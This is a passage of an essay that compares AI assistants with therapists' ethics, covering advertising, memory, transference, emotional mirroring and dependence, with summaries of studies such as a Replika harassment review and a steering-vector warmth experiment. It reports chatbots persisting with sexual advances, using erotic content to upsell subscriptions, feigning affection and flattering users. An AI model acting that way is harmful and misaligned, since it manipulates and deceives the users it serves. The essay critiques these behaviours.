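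Answer independence deals with only part of the conflict. Suppose a therapist gives impartial advice and never mentions advertising, but the receptionist reads the therapist's notes and hands each client a brochure that matches them. Even if the advertisers never saw the notes, most clients would object, because they didn't confide in the therapist so that someone could choose brochures for them.

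In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Clicking an ad opens a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. OpenAI lets advertisers see only the messages that a user sends them directly, but someone who is used to confiding in ChatGPT could easily forget that they are now talking to a sponsored agent.

Meta announced in October 2025, before it launched Muse, that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads and other content on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would leave out topics such as health, religion and politics. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune.

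The problem is sharper when an agent can buy things. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, who all work at Google, describe a user who asks an agent for a better mobile phone contract. The agent finds the contracts on offer, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges to pay the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. They point out that the developer is always a third party to a person's dealings with an AI system, and that its goals may differ from the user's.

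A user who sees an ad still decides whether to buy, but an agent makes that choice for them. If the agent's maker earned a commission from one phone network, the user might never see a cheaper contract from another. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) keep gambling and some other categories out of its shopping features. That is worth doing, but a legitimate product such as a phone contract can still be a bad deal.

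### A relapse, a budget and a weekend away

Suppose a man in Ohio tells his assistant in March that he has lost $900 betting on basketball after two years without gambling. In June he connects his bank account and asks the assistant to manage his spending. In July he asks it to recommend offers for a cheap weekend away.

The budgeting role passes the test in 3.05 fairly easily. The relapse is the most useful thing the assistant could know about his finances, because the assistant can then offer to limit payments to betting sites. A confidant and a bookkeeper who both work for him have compatible obligations. Access to his bank account does give the assistant more power. Under Gottlieb's model, that is a reason to agree in advance on what it may do and how he can end the arrangement.

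The model's behaviour could still harm him. Suppose he writes that he has his gambling under control and wants to move $200 to a betting account. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with or flatter users instead of advising them well, may congratulate him on his progress and send the money. An overly cautious model may question every cash withdrawal for a year. He would then be like the student whose professor could not set aside what came out in therapy.

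When he asks about the weekend away, the company's revenue is also at stake. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, would give him considerable protection. They bar ads for gambling and all ads in conversations about gambling. They also bar ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship, loneliness or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

But these safeguards depend on the content of a conversation, and in July he is talking about hotels. OpenAI may allow a casino resort to advertise a hotel stay if the ad does not focus on gambling. It may also approve American lenders, case by case, to advertise personal loans. In April, OpenAI stopped excluding ads by default from conversations about financial advice, Search Engine Journal reports, although it still excludes them from sensitive ones. If he has left personalisation on, his past chats can influence which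 ad he sees.

This can go badly without anyone intending harm. Suppose a casino hotel pays $2 for each click on its ad. If one in a hundred people who ask about weekend trips clicks, showing the ad earns 2 cents on average. If five in a hundred people with past chats like this man's click, showing it to him earns 10 cents. Software that ranks ads by expected revenue will then favour showing it to him over other travellers, although nobody designed it to look for gamblers. A company would therefore need to screen out such cases. OpenAI's system also weighs relevance and may do so.

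Advertising also does badly on Gottlieb's model. The assistant knows about the relapse and sees his bank balance, and the arrangement has no end date. The advertiser wants a booking, while a confidant ought to want him to stay away from casinos. A colleague would probably advise against combining those roles. The final step would be to ask him plainly whether his relapse may influence the ads he sees, and a setting labelled "Past chats and memory" is a poor substitute for asking.

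The two conflicts are separate. If he paid for a plan without ads, the casino hotel ad would disappear, but the assistant might still send $200 to the betting site. If he were on the free plan and the model handled the $200 request perfectly, the ad could still appear under its advice. Better training can fix how the assistant handles the request, but only a change in how the company makes money can fix the ad problem.

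### Sex and romance

Sexual partner is the second role that psychologists may never combine with that of therapist. Standard 10.05 of their code bans sex with current clients, whoever suggests it. Standard 10.08 extends the ban for at least two years after therapy ends. After that, it allows sex only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist must show that there was no exploitation, given factors such as the length and intensity of the therapy, how it ended and the client's mental state.

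Therapists are banned from sex with current clients because of the grave harm described earlier, and because a therapist who wants an affair is badly placed to judge whether it would be harmless. The rule on former clients exists because the therapist still has influence over them and private knowledge about them after the last session. Without a waiting period, a therapist could end treatment on Friday and start an affair on Monday, and the prospect would distort the therapy long before it ended. The length of the wait is a matter of judgement, and American counsellors have to wait five years.

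The best evidence of something similar in software concerns Replika, the companion app. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analysed 800 user reviews that complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers started with 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, posted from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as possible complaints of sexual harassment, and human annotators rejected 240 as mistakes.

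In 22% of the 800 reviews, users complained that Replika kept making sexual advances after they had objected. In 13%, it sent or requested unwanted photos. In about 11%, the safety features failed, including the setting that lets users choose what kind of relationship they want. One user had picked the "brother" option to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors. Another 40% of the reviews were too short to show what had happened.

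About 12% described what the researchers call a seductive marketing scheme, in which the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked the user to pay for a subscription to continue it. Some users received a blurred erotic picture followed by an ad for the premium plan. This conflict of interest is much cruder than a hotel ad below an answer, because the chatbot acting as the user's confidant also made the sales pitch.

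These figures can't show how many users had such experiences. People who welcomed the advances had no reason to complain, and many who disliked them would have deleted the app without leaving a review. Apart from a test on a sample of 500, the researchers checked only the reviews that the language model had flagged, not the tens of thousands it had passed over. Harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of any month's reviews. They peaked around December 2022, when male avatars gained the ability to send erotic selfies, and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features early the next year, which suggests that the company's decisions mattered.

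A companion app sold openly to adults for romance doesn't breach a boundary just by being romantic, because its users asked for a romantic partner and it isn't providing therapy that romance could undermine. Replika, however, promoted itself as "a companion who cares" and was listed under health and fitness in the app stores. People who came to it for friendship or help with anxiety were also offered erotic pictures for sale, which put the app in a second role they had not chosen. Users who choose romance can still have their boundaries crossed. One who had paid for the romantic setting complained that the chatbot assaulted them in role-play.

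A general-purpose assistant should not start flirting with someone who has told it about a divorce, because that person has not asked for romance. If its maker also wants to sell romance to adults, a waiting period like the one for therapists would achieve little, because the assistant's notes can be as complete after two years as on the first day. Offering the romance as a separate product that starts with an empty memory would help more.

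### Why people want one assistant for everything

A good argument against dividing an assistant's roles too strictly is that people like these products because they don't have to explain themselves twice. An assistant that knows about a separation can avoid suggesting a romantic hotel for two. If the man in Ohio had to use a budgeting assistant that knew nothing of his relapse, it might miss what he most needed it to watch for.

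Psychologists in small communities face a similar problem. The only psychologist in the area may treat their own children's teacher and their own mechanic. Refusing to treat anyone they also know in another way would leave many people without help. Clipson mentions a colleague working with a Native American population who deliberately took part in powwows and round-ups because he believed people there would not otherwise accept him as a therapist.

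Rural psychologists therefore manage some overlapping roles instead of avoiding them all. They can tell clients what will happen if they meet at the school gate, ask a colleague for a second opinion and keep what they hear in therapy out of everything else. If an unforeseen overlap could harm the client, Standard 3.05 requires the psychologist to take reasonable steps to resolve it in the client's interests.

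This parallel supports an assistant that is both secretary and confidant, since the overlap is what makes it useful, but it supports advertising much less. A rural psychologist takes on overlapping roles because the next town is too far away, while a company chooses to sell ads and chooses what information to select them with. OpenAI replies that ads pay for free access, which matters to people who can't afford a subscription. But its own settings show that it can run ads without using memory, so even if the need for revenue justifies showing the man in Ohio a hotel ad, it doesn't justify using his relapse to choose the ad.

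### Three possible remedies

One remedy is to keep separate memories for separate roles. The software could label every entry with the roles that may use it, then put only *M*ᵣ, the entries available to the current role *r*, before each question *q*, rather than the whole memory *M*. In the notation used earlier, the prompt becomes *p* = [*M*ᵣ ‖ *q*]. When one role needs information from another, the software could pass on an instruction without the reason for it. The budgeting role would receive "ask before paying betting sites", much as an employer receives a doctor's note that says someone is unfit for work but doesn't name the illness.

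Separating the roles has limits. Software has to guess which role an entry belongs to, and bank statements will reveal gambling even if the confidant shares nothing. Users also have to decide what information the roles should share, and many won't bother. Separation is most useful for roles that users would be surprised to find connected, such as a confidant and a shopping agent.

A ban on the commercial use of confided material would be stronger, because it would remove the company's reason to exploit a disclosure and would require nothing of the user. But it is hard to decide what counts as confided, since a remark about sleeping badly could be a confession or small talk. The simplest answer is to keep all memories and past chats out of ad selection unless the user deliberately opts in. It seems sensible to make one exception and let the company use a disclosure to withhold an ad. The man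 in Ohio would lose nothing if the company used his relapse to rule out ads for casino hotels.

Disclosing interests is the easiest remedy and the weakest on its own. Labeling a casino hotel's listing as an ad doesn't make the hotel any less tempting to the man. In Gottlieb's model, too, the conversation with the client comes after the tests for harm and doesn't replace them. Disclosure is more valuable when an agent is about to buy something. If it has to state before payment that its maker earns $40 from this phone contract and nothing from the cheaper one, most people will know to reconsider the purchase.

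## Is attachment to an assistant a form of transference?

Even an assistant with separate memories and no advertising can become the most important listener in somebody's life. Therapists see similar attachment in clients who fall in love with them or treat them like a parent. They usually explain it as transference, in which a client carries feelings and expectations from earlier relationships over to the therapist. *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person* (Holohan and Fiske, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a client whose therapist has a haircut or tone of voice like her father's. She gets on badly with her father, so she starts to complain about the therapist, distrust him and miss sessions.

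If users transfer feelings from earlier relationships onto assistants, their love or resentment may have little to do with the assistant. But if the product's design causes the attachment, it would be unfair to blame the user's childhood.

### Freud on love in the consulting room

In "The Dynamics of the Transference", a 1912 paper reprinted in his *Collected Papers*, Freud proposed that temperament and childhood experience give each of us a particular way of loving, which we repeat with new people. He called this pattern a cliché or stereotype, both originally words for a printing plate. People whose need for love is unmet bring expectations to each new person they meet, and a doctor who listens patiently is an obvious target for them. The client adds the doctor to a series that may have begun with a father, mother or brother. Transference is recognisable because the client's feelings go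 beyond anything the doctor's behaviour could justify.

Freud thought that ordinary friendliness towards the doctor helps every kind of treatment. He thought hostility and hidden erotic wishes get in the way, because a patient absorbed in feelings about the doctor stops talking about anything else, which he called resistance.

In *Observations on Transference-Love*, Freud (1915) considers a woman who tells her analyst that she loves him. Freud argues that if they part and she finds another analyst, she will fall in love with the second, and then with a third, so the first has no reason to attribute her love to his own charms.

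Freud argued that an analyst who returned a patient's love would ruin the treatment, because the patient would be acting out an old pattern that she needed to remember and understand. He illustrates this with a story about a dying insurance agent, an unbeliever, whose family sends for a pastor to convert him. After a long talk, the agent still doesn't believe, but he has sold the pastor a policy. An analyst who began an affair to gain influence over a client would probably also fail to change the client and be influenced instead.

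Telling her to suppress her feelings would be no better. She would feel humiliated, and the analyst would be like a magician who summons a spirit and sends it away without asking it a question. Freud also rejected the compromise of claiming to return her affection while avoiding physical contact. He wrote that the treatment depends on truthfulness, and that an analyst who demands honesty can't risk being caught lying.

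The analyst should instead let the patient's feelings persist, refuse to satisfy them and trace them to their origins, a step called interpretation. In a lecture passage from 1916–17, included in the Library of Congress' *Sigmund Freud*, Freud describes interpretation as telling patients that their feelings repeat something earlier, so that they turn the repetition into a memory.

Analysts tell such a client that her love isn't genuine because it copies earlier loves, but Freud weakened this argument by admitting that all love does so. He thought transference love was only somewhat less free and less realistic than ordinary love. In an introduction to a 1993 reprint of the paper, Gabbard prefers to call the feelings displaced rather than unreal, and says that modern analysts see a mixture of a real relationship and remnants of past ones. A client may be fond of her therapist partly because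 he has been kind and reliable for two years, and transference isn't needed to explain that part of her fondness.

Some psychologists have also dropped Freud's sexual theory. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* treats transference as an everyday event. Something about a new acquaintance reminds us of someone important to us, and what we know about that person affects our impression of the acquaintance. In principle, software could trigger this too.

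### Does it help to talk about it?

Two controlled trials tested whether discussing transference helps clients, not whether Freud was right about its origins. *Manual for transference work scale* describes the first, in which researchers randomly assigned 100 adults with depression, anxiety or personality disorders to up to 40 weekly sessions of therapy with transference interpretations (52 people) or without them (48). The interpretations had no main effect.

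Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues (2021), in *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, adapted the design for 69 depressed Norwegians aged 16 to 18. Therapists offered everyone 28 sessions. With 39 of the teenagers, they also explored feelings about the therapist and the therapy, one to three times a session. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, an interview-based rating of how well the teenagers handled relationships, feelings and problems. But their depression scores had diverged a year after treatment, averaging 8.4 on a standard questionnaire in the group that had discussed transference and 14.8 in the other.

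The trial had only a 61% chance of detecting a moderate difference on its main measure, so it could easily have missed one. But the good result for depression comes from an analysis that starts at week 12, a point the researchers chose after looking at the data. The trial offers some support for discussing transference with depressed teenagers, though its therapists were trained and their clients had agreed to treatment.

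### The therapist has feelings too

Countertransference is the therapist's emotional reaction to the client. In 1910, Freud saw it as interference. He thought analysts get no further with a client than their own unresolved problems allow, so he wanted them to analyse themselves before they started practising and to keep doing so. Psychoanalytic institutes later required trainees to undergo analysis with somebody else.

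Later writers also see the therapist's reaction as a source of information. Gabbard (2005), in *Patient-Therapist Boundary Issues*, says that therapist and client usually create it together. For example, a client who was abused in childhood may expect cruelty, and a therapist with certain vulnerabilities may slip into the abuser's role. A therapist who finds one client unusually irritating can ask what each of them is contributing to the reaction.

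This is hard to notice alone. Gabbard, who has seen more than 150 therapists after serious boundary violations, describes a lovesick type who believes they are giving a client love while trying to get it for themselves. In supervision, the therapist describes the sessions to a colleague, who doesn't share those feelings and can ask why this client always gets the nine o'clock appointment. In their own therapy, therapists can explore why they need a client's admiration so badly. Gabbard bases his case for these safeguards on clinical experience. He suspects that Freud's advice to put feelings aside like a surgeon backfired by teaching analysts to hide their feelings from the supervisors who could have helped.

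### From ELIZA to emotional mirroring

In the mid-1960s, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword such as "mother" and used a template to turn the sentence into a question. If it found no keyword, it could return to something the user had mentioned earlier. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was disturbed that such a simple program could affect people so strongly and quickly. The secretary evidently wanted privacy, but nobody knows whether ELIZA reminded her of anyone.

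Current chatbots also respond to the user's mood. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied 39,554 screenshots of conversations that people posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. One AI model extracted the text, with about 90% accuracy in a check of 200 screenshots. Another scored each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions, including joy, love, sadness and anger.

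The researchers then estimated how much the chatbot's score rose with the user's. For joy the slope was 0.33, so if one user's message scored 0.6 higher than another's, the reply scored about 0.2 higher. For sadness the slope was 0.17. Over a whole conversation, a chatbot's emotion scores followed its own user's more closely than a randomly chosen user's. The user usually reached a strong emotion first. Chatbots also expressed more joy and less anger than users overall.

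The random comparison is the most convincing result. The paper also reports an average similarity of 0.46 between users' and chatbots' emotions and tests it against zero, but emotion scores can't be negative, so the similarity couldn't have been below zero. It describes chatbots as amplifying users' feelings, but slopes this far below one suggest partial matching. Some of the matching may come from the topic, since a birthday draws happy words from everybody. People also tend to post funny or shocking screenshots, and the ones in the study averaged only five or six messages. Most importantly, the study didn't measure attachment, so although it shows that companion chatbots follow their users' moods, it doesn't show whether this is why people love them.

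### Is mirroring a kind of countertransference?

In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) accept that users may show something like transference towards a chatbot, but hold that AI has no feelings for the user and so has no countertransference. A chatbot's response to the user's feelings can still resemble countertransference. For example, a chatbot that answers rage with rage looks like a therapist who has lost their temper.

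An assistant's mirroring is a weak parallel to countertransference, even if we leave open whether the assistant has feelings. A therapist's reaction often differs from the client's mood. Suppose a client jokes about losing a fourth job in a year and the therapist feels alarmed. That alarm suggests the joke is covering something, whereas mirroring the client would only produce another joke. Countertransference also depends on the therapist's own past, so a colleague with a different past may see what the therapist has missed. Copies of the same assistant share the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

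Mirroring can still harm a user, so it needs its own check. An assistant can't undergo analysis as a therapist can, but its developers can send it the same question in calm, furious and adoring tones and see whether the advice changes. For example, a user who asks whether to resign should not get bolder advice because they wrote angrily.

### Three rival explanations

Attachment theory began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers. Kelly and colleagues apply it to AI, arguing that responsiveness, consistency and a sense of being understood can activate the same attachment system in adults. The theory predicts that people will become attached to whatever responds reliably, whether or not it resembles anyone from their past, and that they will turn to it when frightened. Transference, by contrast, could occur with an unreliable assistant simply because it sounds like the user's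 father. The two theories still overlap, because attachment researchers also think that early care shapes what people later expect from others.

Another explanation is that attachment to an assistant resembles a parasocial relationship, the one-sided bond that people form with celebrities and fictional characters. This explanation predicts that a bond can form without any reply and that many people will love the same character for the same qualities, but it fits imperfectly because an assistant does reply. In *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) analysed posts about AI romance on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 23 people, 12 of them in such relationships. They concluded that these relationships go beyond parasocial ones because user and AI keep influencing each other. One woman said that her AI partner, Warm, was still himself even when a change of model altered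 how he spoke. Her love evidently didn't depend only on how the chatbot was behaving that day. But she may have been holding on to an image of Warm that she had built up over six months, which isn't evidence that he stood for someone else.

The simplest explanation is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things. Kelly and colleagues cite Reeves and Nass, who argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers and other media. On this view, even a person with no need for company will thank an assistant, and a name, a voice or the word "I" will strengthen the response. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month to Day, a chatbot with hidden conversational goals, and one participant said that it "has a mind of its own."

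The idea of transference adds a prediction that users will react differently to the same message because of their past relationships. Suppose an assistant tells two people that a form is due on Friday and that starting earlier would have helped. One takes this as scheduling advice, but the other, who had a scornful father, feels despised and stays angry for a week. Holohan and Fiske imagine a subtler case, in which a user is relieved that a chatbot doesn't judge her but comes to treat it with disdain because she associates authority with her judgemental mother. If these reactions are transference, users should also have them with the next product they use, just as Freud's patient fell in love with her next doctor too.

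When Holohan and Fiske wrote, nobody had studied transference in AI therapy. Researchers could test for it by asking people to describe their parents and former partners before they start using an assistant. Months later, judges would try to match each person's complaints about the assistant to the right set of descriptions. If the judges did no better than chance, transference would explain little.

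Until somebody does this, responsiveness and humanlike cues seem to better explain why so many people grow fond of the same few products. Transference may explain why some users love or resent an assistant far more than its behaviour warrants. In both cases the company remains responsible, as a therapist does. Freud argued that the analyst evokes the client's love by starting the treatment and so must not profit from it. A company that trains an assistant to be warm, patient and always available invites attachment at least as clearly as the analyst does.

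### Whose need does "I missed you" serve?

Self-disclosure can burden a client, as the therapist with the sick mother realised. Gabbard therefore asks whose needs it serves, but he sees no harm in a therapist chatting with a teenage client about a film they have both seen. When a therapist is obviously angry and the client asks about it, admitting the anger can even help. Therapists should probably not disclose sexual longing for a client.

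A therapist's admission of anger is useful because it confirms something the client has correctly noticed. When an assistant tells a returning user "I missed you", it doesn't confirm anything the user has noticed, though the user may enjoy hearing it and the company may gain another visit. This comes close to the pretended affection that Freud rejected, and his reason also applies here. People who find out that an assistant lied about missing them have less reason to trust what it tells them about their medication.

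Claims about memory need more care because they can be partly true. An assistant that says "You told me in March that you had moved in with your sister" is reporting a stored note. If it says "I've been worrying about you since March," it is claiming months of concern, and the note is no evidence of that. Holohan and Fiske quote a user of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who was delighted that it had "remembered" to check in, although the check-in was scripted. The user put "remembered" in quotation marks, so perhaps they knew this and were delighted anyway.

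An assistant doesn't have to explain its workings in every message. At the end of the month, Yun and colleagues showed participants Day's hidden strategies and the profiles it had built of them. Some felt empowered, but others were disenchanted. The researchers recommend making such information available on demand, which seems sensible for the details. But a user who sincerely asks whether the assistant loves them should get an honest answer the first time. The assistant can still portray a character in love when the user has asked for a story.

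### When a user declares love

Suppose a widower first uses an assistant for probate forms and a year later is talking to it every evening. One night he writes that he loves it and that nobody else understands him. The assistant could say that it is glad the conversations have helped, that it can't honestly claim to love him back, and that he can still come to it for help. Then it might ask about the choir he mentioned last week. It shouldn't say that it loves him too, or paste in a warning that he is talking to a machine, which he knows. It also shouldn't turn cold the next evening, because that would punish him for being candid, and the company shouldn't use the moment to sell him a more affectionate voice.

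A student might treat the assistant as a parent, asking every night whether it is proud of her and whether she may stop working. The assistant can point out that she has finished the chapter she planned and ask whether she wants to stop. That encourages her and leaves the decision with her. If she jokingly calls it Mum, it doesn't need to correct her.

An analyst might then ask whose permission she is really seeking. An assistant usually shouldn't, and Freud's rules suggest why. In a 1913 paper, he condemned analysts who tell a stranger they have just met that he is in love with his mother. He wanted analysts to wait until the client trusted them and was one short step from seeing the point without help. He also told them to leave the transference alone as long as the client kept talking freely.

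The widower asked for help with probate and then for companionship, not for an explanation of his feelings. If he rejects an explanation, the theory allows an analyst to call his objection resistance, which makes the explanation very hard for him to dispute. The explanation could also be wrong in a way that suits the business behind the assistant, because tracing his love to his mother leaves out the people who trained the assistant to be lovable.

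But leaving such feelings unexplored can be harmful. Freud complained that sanatoriums politely ignored patients' love for their doctors, and that this tied patients to the sanatorium and kept them away from real life. He also warned that transference alone can make symptoms disappear, but only for as long as it lasts. This could be true of the widower if he feels better only while he is chatting.

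An assistant can raise that problem without a theory about his childhood, for example by asking whether he still sees his friends. Even therapists often raise transference as an open question, according to *Transference interventions in psychodynamic psychotherapy for adolescent depression*, a 2026 study of therapy sessions. If he asks whether he is repeating something from his marriage, the assistant can discuss it as one possibility and let him judge. A chatbot sold as therapy has more licence to bring up transference unprompted, because its users come for that kind of conversation. Holohan and Fiske want the designers of such products to plan for transference from the start.

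## Does long use make people dependent, and does memory add to it?

A person can be very attached to an assistant without being worse off. In therapy, some reliance is necessary, because a client who never trusted the therapist enough to rely on them would get little from the sessions. Therapists therefore ask whether the reliance is helping the client manage more of life without them.

*Complications of psychotherapy for borderline personality disorder* (Swan, Allison and colleagues, 2025) covers therapy for a condition that involves unstable emotions and trouble controlling impulses. The paper treats dependence as a complication when a client relies on services at the expense of self-management and secure relationships with other people. It also acknowledges that treatment can be awkward, since clients have to trust the clinician while being warned not to become dependent.

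Suppose two clients each email their therapist three times a week between sessions. In January, one writes during panic attacks to ask what to do. By April she writes afterwards to say that she had an attack on the train, used a breathing exercise and stayed on until her stop. The other client asks the therapist to approve her messages to her sister before she sends them, and has stopped asking the friend she used to consult. Both email equally often, but only the first is becoming more independent.

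The therapist might ask the second client what she thinks of her own draft before commenting on it, and bring up the emails at the next session. Swan and colleagues warn that some services punish clients in the name of boundaries, for example by stopping appointments because a client keeps emailing out of hours, and that this can trigger the client's fear of abandonment. The article is a clinical overview of one diagnosis and doesn't test whether any particular limit reduces dependence. It is more useful as a standard for judging dependence than as evidence of how common dependence is.

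The standard needs to be narrower for an assistant, because nobody has to become independent of help with tasks such as tax returns. Dependence here means reliance that persists although it no longer helps, or that crowds out other support. Hours of use don't measure either of these, so a good study has to measure whether people still benefit and whether they still see their friends.

### A month with a chatbot of adjustable warmth

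Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far. They borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. Wanting to use a chatbot after no longer enjoying it would come close to the clinical idea of reliance that outlasts its usefulness.

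In one study, 2,026 British adults began four weeks of talking to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 89% finished. A comparison group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Within the month-long group, the study randomized how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could see their earlier chats. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence.

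The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next as it processes text. They gathered thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. If *h* is the activations at the chosen layer and *v* is the steering vector, the steered model continues with *h* + λ*v*. The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 gives the coldest version and 0 leaves the model unchanged.

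The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and life experiences, and showed an interest in the user. Written instructions can produce the same behaviour, but users can override them. When simulated users asked models to stop acting like a friend, the scores of models following written instructions fell by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model's score hardly changed. Steering also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the experiment used. The warm chatbots therefore probably agreed with people more, which may explain some of their effects.

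After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A company that compared the two only on first conversations would overestimate the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking version almost threefold.

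Every week, participants also rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. People did seem to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it.

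People became most attached to the chatbot when it was moderately warm (λ = 0.5). The warmest version put some of them off, perhaps because it claimed to have more of a human life than they could believe. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.27. Ordinary assistants may therefore already be close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment, without seeming excessive to anyone.

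At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye did so on unpaid time. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single conversation. The 28% is a rough estimate of how many people would do so out of politeness or curiosity.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by how their own ratings changed. For 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. Relationship-seeking chatbots produced one extra person with this pattern for every 20 users. Among users who also discussed personal matters, there was one extra for every 12, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold chatbot. The sorting ignores the size of the change, so someone whose ratings barely moved could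 count. A separate analysis of size gave a result in the same direction, but neither analysis is a diagnosis.

Warmth made no discernible difference to people's depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general wellbeing over the month. It lifted their mood right after a conversation, though less as the weeks passed. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed UK policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. This was because the policy group improved relative to people who had only one conversation, not because the personal group got worse. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to a chatbot about one's troubles takes up time that could do more good elsewhere. Swan and colleagues have a similar worry about therapy that displaces work or education.

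### What memory changed

Kirk and colleagues gave only some participants a chatbot with memory, because withholding earlier chats might reduce attachment. Among participants whose chatbot had memory, 84% thought it was personalised to them, compared with 33% of the others.

Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. On its other effects, Kirk and colleagues write that memory improved some markers of relational health over time but made no difference to most measures. However, people whose chatbot had memory rated it 3 points closer to a friend than a tool, and rated AI in general 4.5 points higher for seeming conscious. Warmth moved the same ratings by about 14 and 11 points.

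Warmth may also make an assistant seem to have memory. People thought the relationship-seeking versions were more personalised even when those versions could not see earlier chats. A company worried about attachment therefore can't solve the problem by switching memory off and leaving the assistant's manner unchanged.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, people's impressions of the new chatbot began to match their impressions of their own companion. This is another hint that a bond may not need a long shared history. But these people were used to AI companions and may have brought their expectations to the new chatbot, and seeing two chatbots as alike is different from being equally attached to both.

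A month of short conversations can't show what years of memory do. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, whereas the histories Min and colleagues collected from regular chatbot users, described earlier, had a median of 364 sessions. After three years, an assistant may hold notes on a user's divorce, diagnosis and quarrels with colleagues. A user who switched to another product would have to explain all of this again, so memory could keep people using an assistant even if it didn't make them fonder of it.

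The researchers also set the timetable, so their experiment couldn't show whether memory makes people choose to come back more often. A company could test this with a year-long trial of consenting new users, turning memory on for half of them. It would need to measure their contact with friends and their use of the assistant for personal decisions, as well as their ratings of it. For now, the evidence that warmth makes people attached is much stronger than the evidence that memory does.

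### Why heavy users look worse off

In another four-week experiment, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in.

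That second result doesn't by itself show that heavy use makes people lonely, because nobody assigned people to be heavy users. Suppose an assistant has no effect on loneliness. Out of 100 lonely people, 60 become heavy users because they have few others to talk to, while out of 100 people who aren't lonely, only 20 do. Then 60 of the 80 heavy users are lonely (75%), compared with 40 of the 120 light users (33%). *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) makes the same point about earlier research on companion apps, in which existing mental health problems might have led people to the apps. Measuring loneliness at the start helps, but someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and chat more as a result.

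Kirk and colleagues' data also suggest that heavy users differ from the start. People who already used AI heavily before the experiment scored 11 points higher on separation distress, and 20 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future, than people who had rarely or never used it. Lonelier and less connected people found the chatbot somewhat less engaging than others did, yet they wanted more AI companionship afterwards. They seem to want it without liking it much, but this is a correlation, and they may want company of any kind.

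Comparing chatbot use with another activity avoids part of this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm, but a large one is unlikely over that period.

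Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more also saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be good or bad. Participants rated it from harmful to helpful on a scale with 4 as its neutral point, and the researchers measured its size as the distance from 4, so someone who answered 6 because Replika had helped would score the same as someone who answered 2 because it had done harm. Guingrich and Graziano argue that seeing the chatbot as human passes its influence on to human relationships. That may be right, but the experiment did not test it directly, because they assigned people only to Replika or word games, not to see the chatbot as human.

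### A year before and a year after

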